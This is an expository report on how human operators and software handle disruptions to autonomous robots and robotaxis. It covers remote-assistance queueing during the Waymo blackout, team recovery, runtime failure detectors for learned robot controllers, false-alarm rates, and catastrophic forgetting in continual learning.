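One supervisor would not be enough, however, because requests sometimes coincide. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to answer, a robot waits about seven minutes on average for the supervisor. A second supervisor cuts the wait to about half a minute. With four supervisors, each is busy for only 15 minutes an hour, so a manager might reasonably question whether all four are needed.

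Then a disruption affects every robot, and each one needs help after every 5 minutes of work. Four supervisors can handle two requests a minute, so each of the thirty robots gets help once every 15 minutes. In that time, it works for 5 minutes, waits for 8, and spends 2 getting help. The robots therefore work only a third of the time.

| Situation | Working | Getting an answer | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
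| Normal day, 30 robots, 4 supervisors | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Disruption, 30 robots, 4 supervisors | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Disruption, 30 robots, 8 supervisors | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Disruption, 30 robots that ask half as often, 4 supervisors | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Disruption, 15 robots, 4 supervisors | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The figures are averages that assume evenly spaced requests. Random timing would lower some of them a little. With 15 robots, for example, about nine would be working instead of ten.

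During the disruption, the supervisors answer about four times as many requests as on a normal day, but the number of working robots falls by two-thirds. A manager who looked only at how many requests the supervisors answered would think the recovery was going well.

Either doubling the staff or halving the number of requests gets twenty robots working. Halving the requests is usually easier to arrange at short notice, especially if they are all about the same problem. A supervisor who could send all the robots one message that the lamps are out would save staff from answering hundreds of separate requests.

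Withdrawing half the robots barely reduces output, because the supervisors can keep only about ten working and the rest wait in the queue. A waiting robot may do no harm on a factory floor, but it blocks traffic on a street. This is a strong argument for Koopman's view that Waymo should have cut back earlier. The argument assumes that the withdrawn robots have somewhere safe to go and can get there without asking for help, which was not true of every Waymo car.

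Staffing for the average is risky because it treats requests as independent. If the thirty robots asked for help independently and always got an immediate answer, the chance of finding ten or more needing help at a given moment would be about one in 50 million, but during a shared disruption it is normal for that many to need help at once. Any comparison of a handover with slowing down or pausing also has to include the handover's time in the queue.

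Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by the shortage of staff. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent responds to the car that has waited longest but another stopped car is in front of it, the first car still can't move and may have to request help again. Agents would need to clear the front car first, which requires seeing the whole street instead of one car at a time.

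### What changed after the outage

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests. A sudden rise in cars' questions about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in that region no longer need to ask about each dark signal, a Waymo director told the city hearing reported by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. As in the queue example, one answer serves many robots. Waymo also described a system for prioritizing problems and more training for its emergency hotline staff.

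If the cars ask for confirmation less often, people also check fewer of their decisions. During a blackout, police officers may direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo needs to show that its cars can read these signals correctly before it lets them cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation.

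The fix is also specific to traffic lights. When heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco area on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled. Reducing the fleet early is consistent with the lesson from the queue, but a flood and a blackout are too different to compare the results fairly.

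Waymo's published staffing figures don't show whether it has enough remote agents, because it has not disclosed how often its vehicles request help. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took one minute to answer, they could handle one per vehicle every 43 minutes. To keep the same ratio for the 4,488 vehicles in the November recall, Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty.

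California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer first responders' hotline calls within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that the hotline requirement took effect on 1 July and that remote assistants must be trained and able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop.

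The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars. Companies must also report each "immobilization", but the term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of the long stops on 20 December would not have qualified, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The utilities regulator collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential. The most useful figure for planning handovers would be how long each car waited for an answer.

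### How quickly a team settles after a failure

A person who becomes free still has to coordinate with everyone else. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues studied this in two experiments with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One participant planned the route and another took photographs. The researchers told them that the pilot was an autonomous agent, but it was a trained experimenter, which let the researchers control when and how it failed. The team had to photograph 11 to 20 targets in each 40-minute mission.

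The researchers recorded 39 signals every second, covering messages, controls and the aircraft itself. They measured how varied the combinations of signals were within a moving time window. Variety rises when a team abandons its routine and tries new ways of working, and falls as it settles. The time this takes, called the relaxation time, gives a recovery time for the team's coordination as well as for its output.

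The timing of this reorganisation correlated consistently with how efficiently teams photographed targets, but less consistently with their overall mission score or with whether they got the photograph affected by the failure. A supervisor could therefore use the measure as an early sign of trouble, but it would be weak evidence that a team had recovered.

Grimm and colleagues also scored resilience by subtracting a team's efficiency on the target affected by the failure from its efficiency on the next target. Suppose one team's efficiency is 400 and then 900, a second team's is 850 and then 900, and a third's is 300 and then 350. Their resilience scores are 500, 50 and 50. The failure barely affected the second team, and the third performed poorly on both targets, yet they get the same score and both appear less resilient than the first. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Like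 Henry and Ramirez-Marquez's recovery ratio, the score needs to be reported with the performance levels.

The skill of individual operators also matters, but it is hard to simulate because people's behaviour varies so much. Simone, Bortolini and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations*, therefore put real people into the simulation. They tested expert and novice operators at an experimental oil and gas plant under simulated cyber-attack. Where an attack would be too dangerous to carry out on the equipment, they use a digital model instead.

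They distinguish three roles for the operator: watching the automation, changing its settings, and working the valves by hand. This distinction helps in planning a handover because each role requires different skills. On the sorting line, an operator who can sort parts perfectly may not know how to restore an earlier version of the model. Even someone with years of experience may have little practice with a particular failure, as Bainbridge's argument would predict for any failure that the automation normally handles.

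### Fixing a cell from a distance

Some failures require physical help as well as advice. If a robot drops a part in its cell, somebody usually has to stop the cell, walk in, pick up the part and restart. Itadera and Domae (2023), in *Motion Priority Optimization Framework toward Automated and Teleoperated Robot Cooperation*, propose leaving a second, remotely controlled robot in the cell so that a person can use it to remove the part while production continues.

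The two robots can get in each other's way, so the software sets their priority on a scale from 0, which favours the production robot, to 1, which favours the recovery robot. When they are about to collide, the software slows their movements towards each other according to this value. Always favouring the recovery robot removes the dropped part soonest but reduces output the most. Itadera and Domae instead search for the value that gives the most production while keeping the time the part lies in the cell below a limit. Their simulator models both jobs as simple reaching movements, so it leaves out much of the difficulty of grasping a dropped part.

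Suppose the usual procedure stops a cell for eight minutes, six of which are spent entering, leaving and restarting it. At 6 parts a minute, the stop loses 48 parts, and a remotely controlled robot could save at least 36 of them if it worked as quickly as a person. But the factory has to buy and maintain that robot, and someone still has to be free to control it. If a power cut made parts fall in thirty cells at once, the cells would again have to wait in a queue for an operator.

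### Fatigue and trust

Fatigue and lost trust are secondary effects that can outlast the disruption. In the queue example, the supervisors go from being busy a quarter of the time to having no breaks. If tired supervisors took 3 minutes per answer instead of 2, the number of working robots would fall from ten to below seven, and the queue would get longer.

*Synergy Over Spiral* (Dhar and Saha, 2025) models both costs in a computer simulation, with no human participants, of a robot that helps a warehouse worker collect orders. Over 50 picking tasks, the robot chooses how much to help and the simulated worker chooses how hard to work. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.05 after a success and falls by 0.5 after a severe failure, so one severe failure cancels ten successes.

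| Version of the model | Productivity | Final fatigue | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success means the worker's effort matches the robot's help | 50 | about 50 | 0 |
| Success means the robot reduces the worker's fatigue | 98 | about 50 | about 1 |
| Second definition, with random disruptions | 50 | 87.5 | 0.60 |
| The same, with extra help after severe failures | 50 | 72.5 | 0.95 |

Productivity nearly doubled between the first two versions because Dhar and Saha changed the definition of a successful interaction. The outcome therefore depends heavily on an assumption about what people value, and factory managers should not expect the same gain.

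In the last version, the robot gives extra help for three tasks after each severe failure. Dhar and Saha report that trust recovered over 75% faster. The worker also ended less tired, below the model's fatigue limit of 80. But even in the simulation, productivity stayed at 50, the same as when trust had collapsed completely. The extra help could still be worthwhile for the worker's sake.

Operators can also trust a robot too much. An operator who has just watched the arm put red parts in the brown box should trust it less until someone fixes the cause. In their second experiment, Grimm and colleagues included training in trust calibration, which means matching trust to the machine's reliability. On the sorting line, a manager could check an operator's calibration by counting how many of the arm's mistakes the operator catches and how often the operator overrides the arm when it is right.

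## How can a learned controller detect that it should not continue?

How early a robot's software detects a failure determines which responses are still possible. If the software detects right away that a part is starting to slip from the gripper, the arm can slow down, put the part back on the belt or call the operator. Slowing down no longer helps once the part has fallen.

Researchers test failure detectors by running a robot through many episodes, each a single attempt at a task. A missed alarm is a failed episode in which the detector raised no alarm. A false alarm is an alarm in an episode that would have succeeded. Detection delay is the time from the start of the failure to the alarm. These measures trade off, since a more sensitive detector misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, and one that waits for more evidence has a longer delay. The acceptable delay depends on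 the response. Two seconds' warning is enough for a pause, but some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 26 seconds to take over.

### Five signals of trouble

| Method | Input | Rule | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The probability the model gives its own choice | Ask if the probability is below a fixed value | The model is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement | Actions proposed by several models, or several proposals from one | Raise an alarm if they differ too much | All the proposals share a mistake, or differ because several actions would work |
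| Novelty score | Camera images, or the model's internal summary of them | Raise an alarm if they differ too much from successful runs | A harmless change sets it off, or a familiar scene goes wrong |
| Conformal prediction | The model's probabilities, and past cases with known answers | Ask unless exactly one answer is plausible | Conditions no longer match the past cases |
| Learned failure score | Records of successful and failed runs | Raise an alarm if the score is too high | The failure is unlike any in the records |

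CORAL's threshold K is an example of the first method. This method adds little computation because the model already calculates the probability, but it works poorly on larger models. *SAFE* (2025) compared several signals on vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The table gives averages from its simulations. Each figure is the chance that a failed run gets a worse score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

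| Signal | Tasks used to build the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (four versions) | 48–56% | 54–62% |
| Disagreement among ten proposed actions (five versions) | 60–71% | 62–71% |
| Novelty, by random network distillation | 75% | 66% |
| Learned failure score (two versions) | 81–82% | 77–78% |

The confidence figures cover only two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large. A model's confidence in its next small movement seems to be a poor predictor of whether the whole task will succeed.

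Engineers can measure disagreement by training several copies of a model from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on situations the training data covered and to differ elsewhere. But copies trained only on bright images may all wrongly label a dark brown part as red. Running several large models also takes a lot of computation, so researchers often draw several proposals from one model instead.

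Differences between proposals can be harmless. If a robot can go around an obstacle on the left or the right, half its proposals may go each way, so their variance is high even though both routes work. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy is low when the proposals form a few tight clusters and high when they are scattered.

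Random network distillation is one way to score how unfamiliar an image is. A fixed network with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and engineers train a second network to reproduce those numbers on images from successful runs. The second network is accurate on familiar images and poor on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the score. However, a high score does not necessarily mean the robot is failing. A new poster on the wall might raise the score without affecting the robot's work.

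A learned controller can detect that it should not continue by using a failure score trained on outcomes. The *SAFE* detector reads the robot model's internal activity and adds less than a millisecond of computing time, but training it requires recordings of failures, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect.

### Asking for help on a budget

*ThriftyDAgger*, a method that Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, combined two of these signals and limited how often the robot could call a person. It measured novelty by how much several models disagreed, and risk by a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing its task. The supervisor chose how often the robot should ask for help, and the software kept requests near that rate by setting its thresholds from recent scores.

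A budget keeps the workload predictable in normal operation but causes trouble in a disruption. Suppose the budget allows 5 requests per 100 parts, and after the lamp fails the arm would put 30 in every 100 parts in the wrong box. If the thresholds stay fixed, requests will exceed the budget. If the software raises them to stay within the budget, the arm will misplace at least 25 of those parts without requesting help, which hides the disruption from the person who could fix it. The software should therefore respond to a sudden rise in scores by pausing the arm or calling the technician, not just by raising the threshold.

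### A set of plausible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one calculated from past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The software keeps every action whose probability is above the threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

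The software sets the cut-off using calibration cases with known answers. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With N cases and an accepted error rate ε, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the prediction set includes every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

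Suppose an operator labels nine parts on the sorting line, and their scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85. The manager accepts an error rate of 20%. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every colour with a probability of at least 0.40.

| Part | Red | Brown | Green | Set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red part, lamp on | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Red | Sort alone |
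| Dirty brown part, lamp on | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Red, brown | Ask |
| Brown part, lamp off | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Red | Sort alone, into the wrong box |

CORAL's threshold of about 0.38 would let the arm sort the dirty part as red, because it ignores a close second.

The set contains the correct answer with a guaranteed probability of at least 1 − ε, here 80%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets and so more requests for help. If the person always answers correctly, the robot completes at least 80% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

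The 80% guarantee is an average over all parts, including those the robot asks about, so the robot can be wrong on more than 20% of the parts it sorts alone. If it asks about 40 parts in 100 and the sets for those parts always contain the right colour, all 20 permitted errors could fall among the other 60, an error rate of one in three.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine parts, about one calibration set in ten would give a true rate below 63%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and chose a stricter cut-off, so that the true rate meets the target for 99% of calibration sets.

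### What a disruption does to the guarantee

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the joint distribution staying the same when the cases are reordered. This means the new case does not differ systematically from the calibration cases. Independent draws from the same conditions meet this requirement.

The failed lamp breaks it, because all nine calibration parts were brightly lit and the next part is dark. The outcome in the last row of the table can then become the usual one without contradicting any theorem. Slower changes have the same effect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior, and concludes that long-term use needs repeated recalibration.

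A robot's own actions can also break the assumption. Each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps within a task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each by the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that updating a controller's safety margins can also invalidate the guarantee, because the new behaviour changes the scores. Online learning can invalidate it for the same reason.

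On a sorting line, recalibration could be quick. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 labelled parts, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. An operator who takes over when the lamp fails could label 19 parts in under two minutes at the normal belt speed. The new cut-off would reflect the dark scene, but it would be valid only while the light stayed the same and the model did no further learning, and it would probably lead to many more requests.

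### How well do recent detectors work?

Most detectors for moving robots instead use conformal prediction calibrated only on successful runs, and raise an alarm when a score leaves the range those runs produced. The guarantee limits false alarms in new successful runs under the same conditions, but does not cover how many failures the detector catches.

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both the images are unfamiliar and the proposed actions are scattered. They tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones, where one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair. To cause failures, they changed conditions such as block size and the chair's starting position.

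| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, threshold with the guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum episode length |
| Both signals, looser threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal, looser threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The time of alarm covers only the failures that the detector caught. FIPER's main results use the looser threshold in the middle row, which the guarantee does not cover. Even with the guaranteed threshold, the false alarm rate was well above the 1–10% limit that Römer and colleagues had set. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because many of the successful test runs took place under changed conditions. The last row shows the risk of combining detectors so that either one can raise an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a similar warning about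 its own pair of detectors, one for erratic movements and one for lack of progress.

A detector can also score well by waiting. In many tests, a successful episode ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until time runs out. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time will catch the failures and spare most successes without using any information about what the robot is doing. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a timed alarm of this kind. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, on which guessing scores 0.5. The timed alarm matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On the task with the T-shaped object, it scored 0.97 and FIPER scored 0.71.

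The clock's alarms come late, and it never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms. But FIPER's early warnings were weak too. Among episodes still running a quarter of the way through, FIPER scored between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data, while a clock can only score 0.5. Li and colleagues also ran 816 new episodes with another robot model, changing only whether an episode stopped at success. Stopping at success raised the clock's score from 0.50 to 0.97. This is strong evidence that published accuracy figures can overstate how well a detector recognises trouble. It also suggests that every robot should have a simple time limit as a backstop, since one takes almost no effort to add.

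Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, report better results from monitoring the model's internal activity. Their detector, MIND, breaks this activity into features that match ideas such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". It raises an alarm if the pattern of features looks wrong for three frames in a row. In simulation, they moved and rotated objects until 30% of attempts failed. MIND caught 99% of the failures with 3% false alarms, typically 10 steps after the failure began. In their tests, an alarm based only on unusually long attempts came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, so MIND was detecting more than elapsed time.

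Detecting failures was harder on the real robot. Its arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stack two cups inside a third. On the stove task, the best version of MIND detected 8 of 11 failures, about two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. On the cup task, it detected every failure involving the second cup but none involving the first. The main version did not clearly beat chance on either task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, because the operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong.

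MIND also gives a reason for each alarm, which could help a person taking over. In one simulated failure, the reason was that the gripper was about to close although the model had not registered the bowl as within reach. So far these reasons are unreliable, and a wrong one could lead the operator to check for the wrong problem. On the stove task, MIND identified the right failure in 3 of the 8 cases that could be checked.

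Results also vary by task. The detector in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the current image and predicts where the robot's next actions will lead. On a real robot, its balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. On the same recordings, FIPER equalled it on the cubes but scored 0.51 on the cloth, which is close to guessing.

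Computing time adds to the delay. Liu and colleagues measured 225 milliseconds per check for FIPER, which must sample many proposed actions, and 10 milliseconds for the part of ReAP that uses only images. An arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 22.5 centimetres during the FIPER check and 1 centimetre during the ReAP check.

Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so their experiment can't show whether an alarm would have prevented a failure. An older study, *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2017), tested a robot arm that acted on its alarms. The researchers had people and tools bump into the arm as it moved objects or opened a drawer. When the software detected something abnormal, the arm went back to an earlier step and tried again, and it recovered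 88% of the time on average. Going back a step needs no operator, but it only helps if the cause has gone away, so a second attempt under a dead lamp would probably fail too.

### Detectors under unfamiliar conditions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) examined how a *SAFE* detector performs when conditions differ from those in calibration. The team trained and calibrated the detector on ordinary runs of a real robot arm, then tested it with clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1.

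| Detector | Robot model π0 | Robot model π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every episode | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE*, ordinary runs only | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| *SAFECAST*, with varied runs added | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With both robot models, the detector built on ordinary runs scored lower than an alarm that always goes off. The always-on alarm scores well partly because failures were common. Its score of 0.73 with π0 implies that about 58% of those test episodes failed. An always-on alarm would be useless in a factory, but a detector that scores below it has clearly lost much of its value.

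*SAFECAST* adds runs with extra objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This helped with both models, though with π0 the detector still did worse than the constant alarm. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that the extra runs do not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail under changes missing from those runs. For the sorting line, engineers should therefore collect calibration runs with the lamp off, the camera dirty and the belt crowded.

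### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 episode in 100 fails, and a detector catches 90% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 successes. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

In general, if p is the share of episodes that fail, d the share of failures caught and f the share of successes with a false alarm, then

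share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this formula to the detectors above, assuming their rates stay the same when failures become rarer. For MIND on the stove, one false alarm in an estimated eight successes gives a false-alarm rate of 12.5%.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Real alarms if 1 in 100 episodes fails | Real alarms if 30 in 100 fail |
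|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 5% | 15% | 89% |
| FIPER, looser threshold | 91% | 35% | 3% | 53% |
| MIND, simulation | 99% | 3% | 25% | 93% |
| MIND, real stove task | 73% | 12.5% | 6% | 71% |

Researchers usually make failures common in their tests so that they have enough to study. In the real stove task, 8 of the 9 alarms correctly signalled a failure, but in a factory where the robot failed once in 100 attempts, only about 1 alarm in 18 would be correct.

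At twelve parts a minute, the example detector would raise about 42 alarms in an hour of sorting 720 parts. If each alarm pauses the arm for 20 seconds, the line loses 14 minutes, 12 of them to false alarms. Each failure caught comes with 5.5 false alarms, so catching it takes 6.5 pauses, or 130 seconds. Even if pausing prevents every failure the detector catches, pausing at every alarm saves time only if a failure takes more than 130 seconds to fix. It may still be worthwhile if a failure could damage the product or hurt someone.

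If each alarm instead takes 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the operator spends 21 minutes on them, usually finds nothing wrong, and may start to dismiss alarms without looking. With thirty robots each finishing an episode a minute, the same rates would keep 3.5 of the four supervisors in the earlier queue example busy.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If another detector with the same rates has to agree before an alarm is raised, 77% of alarms are real, but the pair misses 19% of failures instead of 10%. Two detectors that use the same camera often make the same mistakes. A check with a different sensor, such as weighing the box to see if a part arrived, is more likely to be independent.

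If the lamp fails and 30 in 100 parts go wrong, 89% of the example detector's alarms are real, but the operator has learned to expect false ones. The number of alarms is then more informative than any single alarm. The operator would normally see three or four in five minutes, but about 18 with the lamp out. Software could treat such a jump as a sign that conditions have changed and stop the arm until somebody checks.

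This works only if the detector still catches failures in the dark, which the *SAFECAST* results make doubtful. If the model's confidence is as high on dark images as on bright ones, alarms may not increase at all. A cheap light sensor beside the camera would detect the darkness directly, but it would not help with a dirty lens or a new kind of part.

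## Which assumptions of the cost calculation fail for learned controllers?

Researchers at Sandia designed the resilience cost for systems such as petrochemical plants, which don't learn from a disruption. Applying it to a learned controller assumes that removing the cause of a disruption ends it, that the analyst can observe performance, that help doesn't change the robot, and that penalizing help doesn't affect what the robot learns to do. The experiments with CORAL, the robot that sorts coloured objects, give reason to doubt all four assumptions.

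### A second fall after the repair

An analyst who assumes the disruption ends with the repair will stop counting losses soon after the technician replaces the lamp. In Rimawi's four runs on the real robot, that analyst would have missed much of the loss. The table shows the share of objects the person had to sort.

| Policy | Lamp on, before the failure | Lamp off | Lamp back on |
|---|---|---|---|
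| CORAL's own rule | 21% | 47% | 51% |
| Weighted sum | 13% | 24% | 61% |
| Game | 16% | 26% | 57% |
| Q-learning | 23% | 9% | 42% |

In every run, the person did more of the sorting after the lamp came back on than while it was off. Rimawi had withdrawn the weighted sum, the game and Q-learning by then, so losing their support explains part of the rise under those policies. But CORAL's own rule ran throughout, and the person's share of the sorting rose under it too.

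The cause is catastrophic forgetting, which Rimawi and Todescato describe as the robot's "addiction" to the disruption. The model has one set of weights, and training on dark images overwrites the values that worked for bright ones.

Suppose a model measures how red each part looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the lamp, red parts score 0.8 and brown parts 0.4, so the model learns to classify anything above 0.6 as red. In the dark, the scores halve to 0.4 and 0.2, and the operator's answers lower the cut-off to 0.3. When the lamp comes back on, brown parts score 0.4 again, which is now above the cut-off, so the arm puts them in the red box until new answers raise the cut-off again.

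Rimawi also tested conditions that changed repeatedly between disturbed and normal. He divided the number of ACR readings below the acceptable minimum by the number at or above it, so a lower ratio is better. Each percentage is the share of all readings that fell below the minimum, calculated from the ratio.

| Disruptive state | Without support | With Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 (26%) | 0.04 (4%) |
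| Second | 0.36 (26%) | 0.05 (5%) |
| Third | 1.6 (62%) | 0.17 (15%) |
| Fourth | 1.4 (58%) | 0.03 (3%) |

Without support, the later disruptions were much worse than the earlier ones, so an analyst who measured only the first disruption would underestimate the rest. Q-learning helped a lot, perhaps because Rimawi treated each repair as a new disruption and kept the policy available. In the single run on the real robot, he withdrew the policy before the lamp came back on, and the robot did not settle again.

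The evidence from this test is limited, however, because Rimawi does not say whether it used the real robot or the simulator, and he leaves the comparison with other policies to future work.

### Do larger robot models forget too?

Recent experiments suggest that learned controllers forget earlier tasks when trained on new ones, unless engineers take a simple precaution. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained a large robot model on five tasks for a real arm, one after another, and scored each task out of 100. Models trained on a single task averaged 86.9, while the model trained on all five in sequence averaged 31.4. It scored 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second.

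The precaution, experience replay, is to store some old examples and mix them into later training. It raised the average to 97.2. Storing 2% of the recorded episodes was enough to prevent any average loss on earlier tasks, while storing 0.2% led to a loss of about 9 points. The loss also depended on how often the model revisited the stored examples, and was about 21 points when only 5% of training batches came from the store.

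*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results, though it sounds more optimistic. In one set of simulated tasks, two large models' success rates on earlier tasks fell by 70 and 75 percentage points without replay, but hardly fell with it. Prior training on large datasets made replay more effective. When replay used 2% of the old data, the large models lost 10–20 points, compared with 40–50 for small models trained from scratch. A few steps of further training also restored skills that seemed lost.

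Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting because the tasks are too similar and may have appeared in the models' earlier training data. Their concern is reasonable, but the two papers agree that replay prevents most of the loss. Both papers studied robots learning new tasks rather than working under changed lighting, so they provide only indirect evidence about a failed lamp.

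Replay would not be enough in the example with the red and brown parts. A score of 0.4 means brown under the lamp and red in the dark, so no single cut-off can work in both conditions. The model would also need information about whether the lamp is on. A large model might infer this from the rest of the scene, but a small one whose only input is the colours of a single object might not.

Rimawi proposes, but has not built, a system of several models in which a primary model recognises the current conditions and selects which model to use. On a sorting line, a light sensor could switch between a model for bright scenes and one for dark scenes. An even simpler repair is to save a copy of the model before it learns from dark images and restore that copy when the lamp works again.

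### Confident and wrong

Sandia's formula compares targeted output with actual output, which someone has to measure. Rimawi's ACR instead tracks the model's confidence. Raising the low threshold K wouldn't solve the problem of a model that is confident and wrong.

Suppose 120 objects arrive in ten minutes, 40 each of red, green and blue. The lamp is off, and the model calls every object red with a confidence of 0.9. The ACR is 1, so the performance curve stays flat and the systemic impact appears to be zero. But 80 objects are in the wrong box, so the resilience cost is at least 80/120, or 0.67.

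Worse, the error can prevent its own correction. The recovery software starts only when the ACR falls to 0, which never happens here. The robot also never asks for help, so it gets no answers that could correct the model.

The 2024 version by Rimawi and Todescato is better in this respect. It counts the robot as autonomous only after the robot has finished with an object, so the person has a chance to correct a mistake. A correction also returns the robot to its learning state.

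Even this version could miss the failure. In the experiment, objects arrived in the order red, green, blue, so any five in a row include one or two red ones. If the model called everything red and the person corrected every mistake, the ACR would be either 0.2 or 0.4 until the corrections improved the model, and would never reach 0, the level that marks the start of a disruption. Two of every three readings would meet the experiment's acceptable minimum of 0.40. If the person caught only half of the mistakes, the ACR would average 0.67, although the model was right only a third of the time.

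In the Q-learning run on the real robot, the robot sorted a larger share of objects alone after the lamp failed than before. It may have become better at sorting in the dark than in the light, but it is at least as likely that the policy made it act alone when it should have asked for help. We can't tell which without a count of misplaced objects.

The best fix is to check a random sample of sorted parts, because the robot's own requests for help cover only the parts it was unsure about. A few checks are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy. If two-thirds of parts are in the wrong box, the chance that five randomly chosen parts are all correct is about 0.4%. Smaller declines take more checks to find; with an error rate of 5%, for example, an operator would have to check 59 parts for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

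### Help that changes the robot

In Sandia's formula, recovery effort is a resource that the recovery uses up. This fits the ten minutes the technician spends replacing a lamp, which leave the sorting model unchanged. But in *CAIS-DMA*, learning from the person's answer is itself a recovery action, so an answer can be worth much more than the time it took, or do harm, depending on what comes next.

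The value of a person's answer depends on how soon a technician will arrive to make the repair, which a fixed cost per interaction doesn't capture. Suppose a robot needs 40 answers to learn to sort in the dark and another 40 to relearn the bright scene after the repair. If the robot didn't learn, the person would have to sort every part during the outage, at 6 parts a minute. Learning therefore saves the person work only if the outage lasts longer than about 13 minutes, the time it takes to sort 80 parts. If the technician can restore a saved copy of the bright-scene model, the robot doesn't need the second 40 answers, and learning saves work after about 7 minutes.

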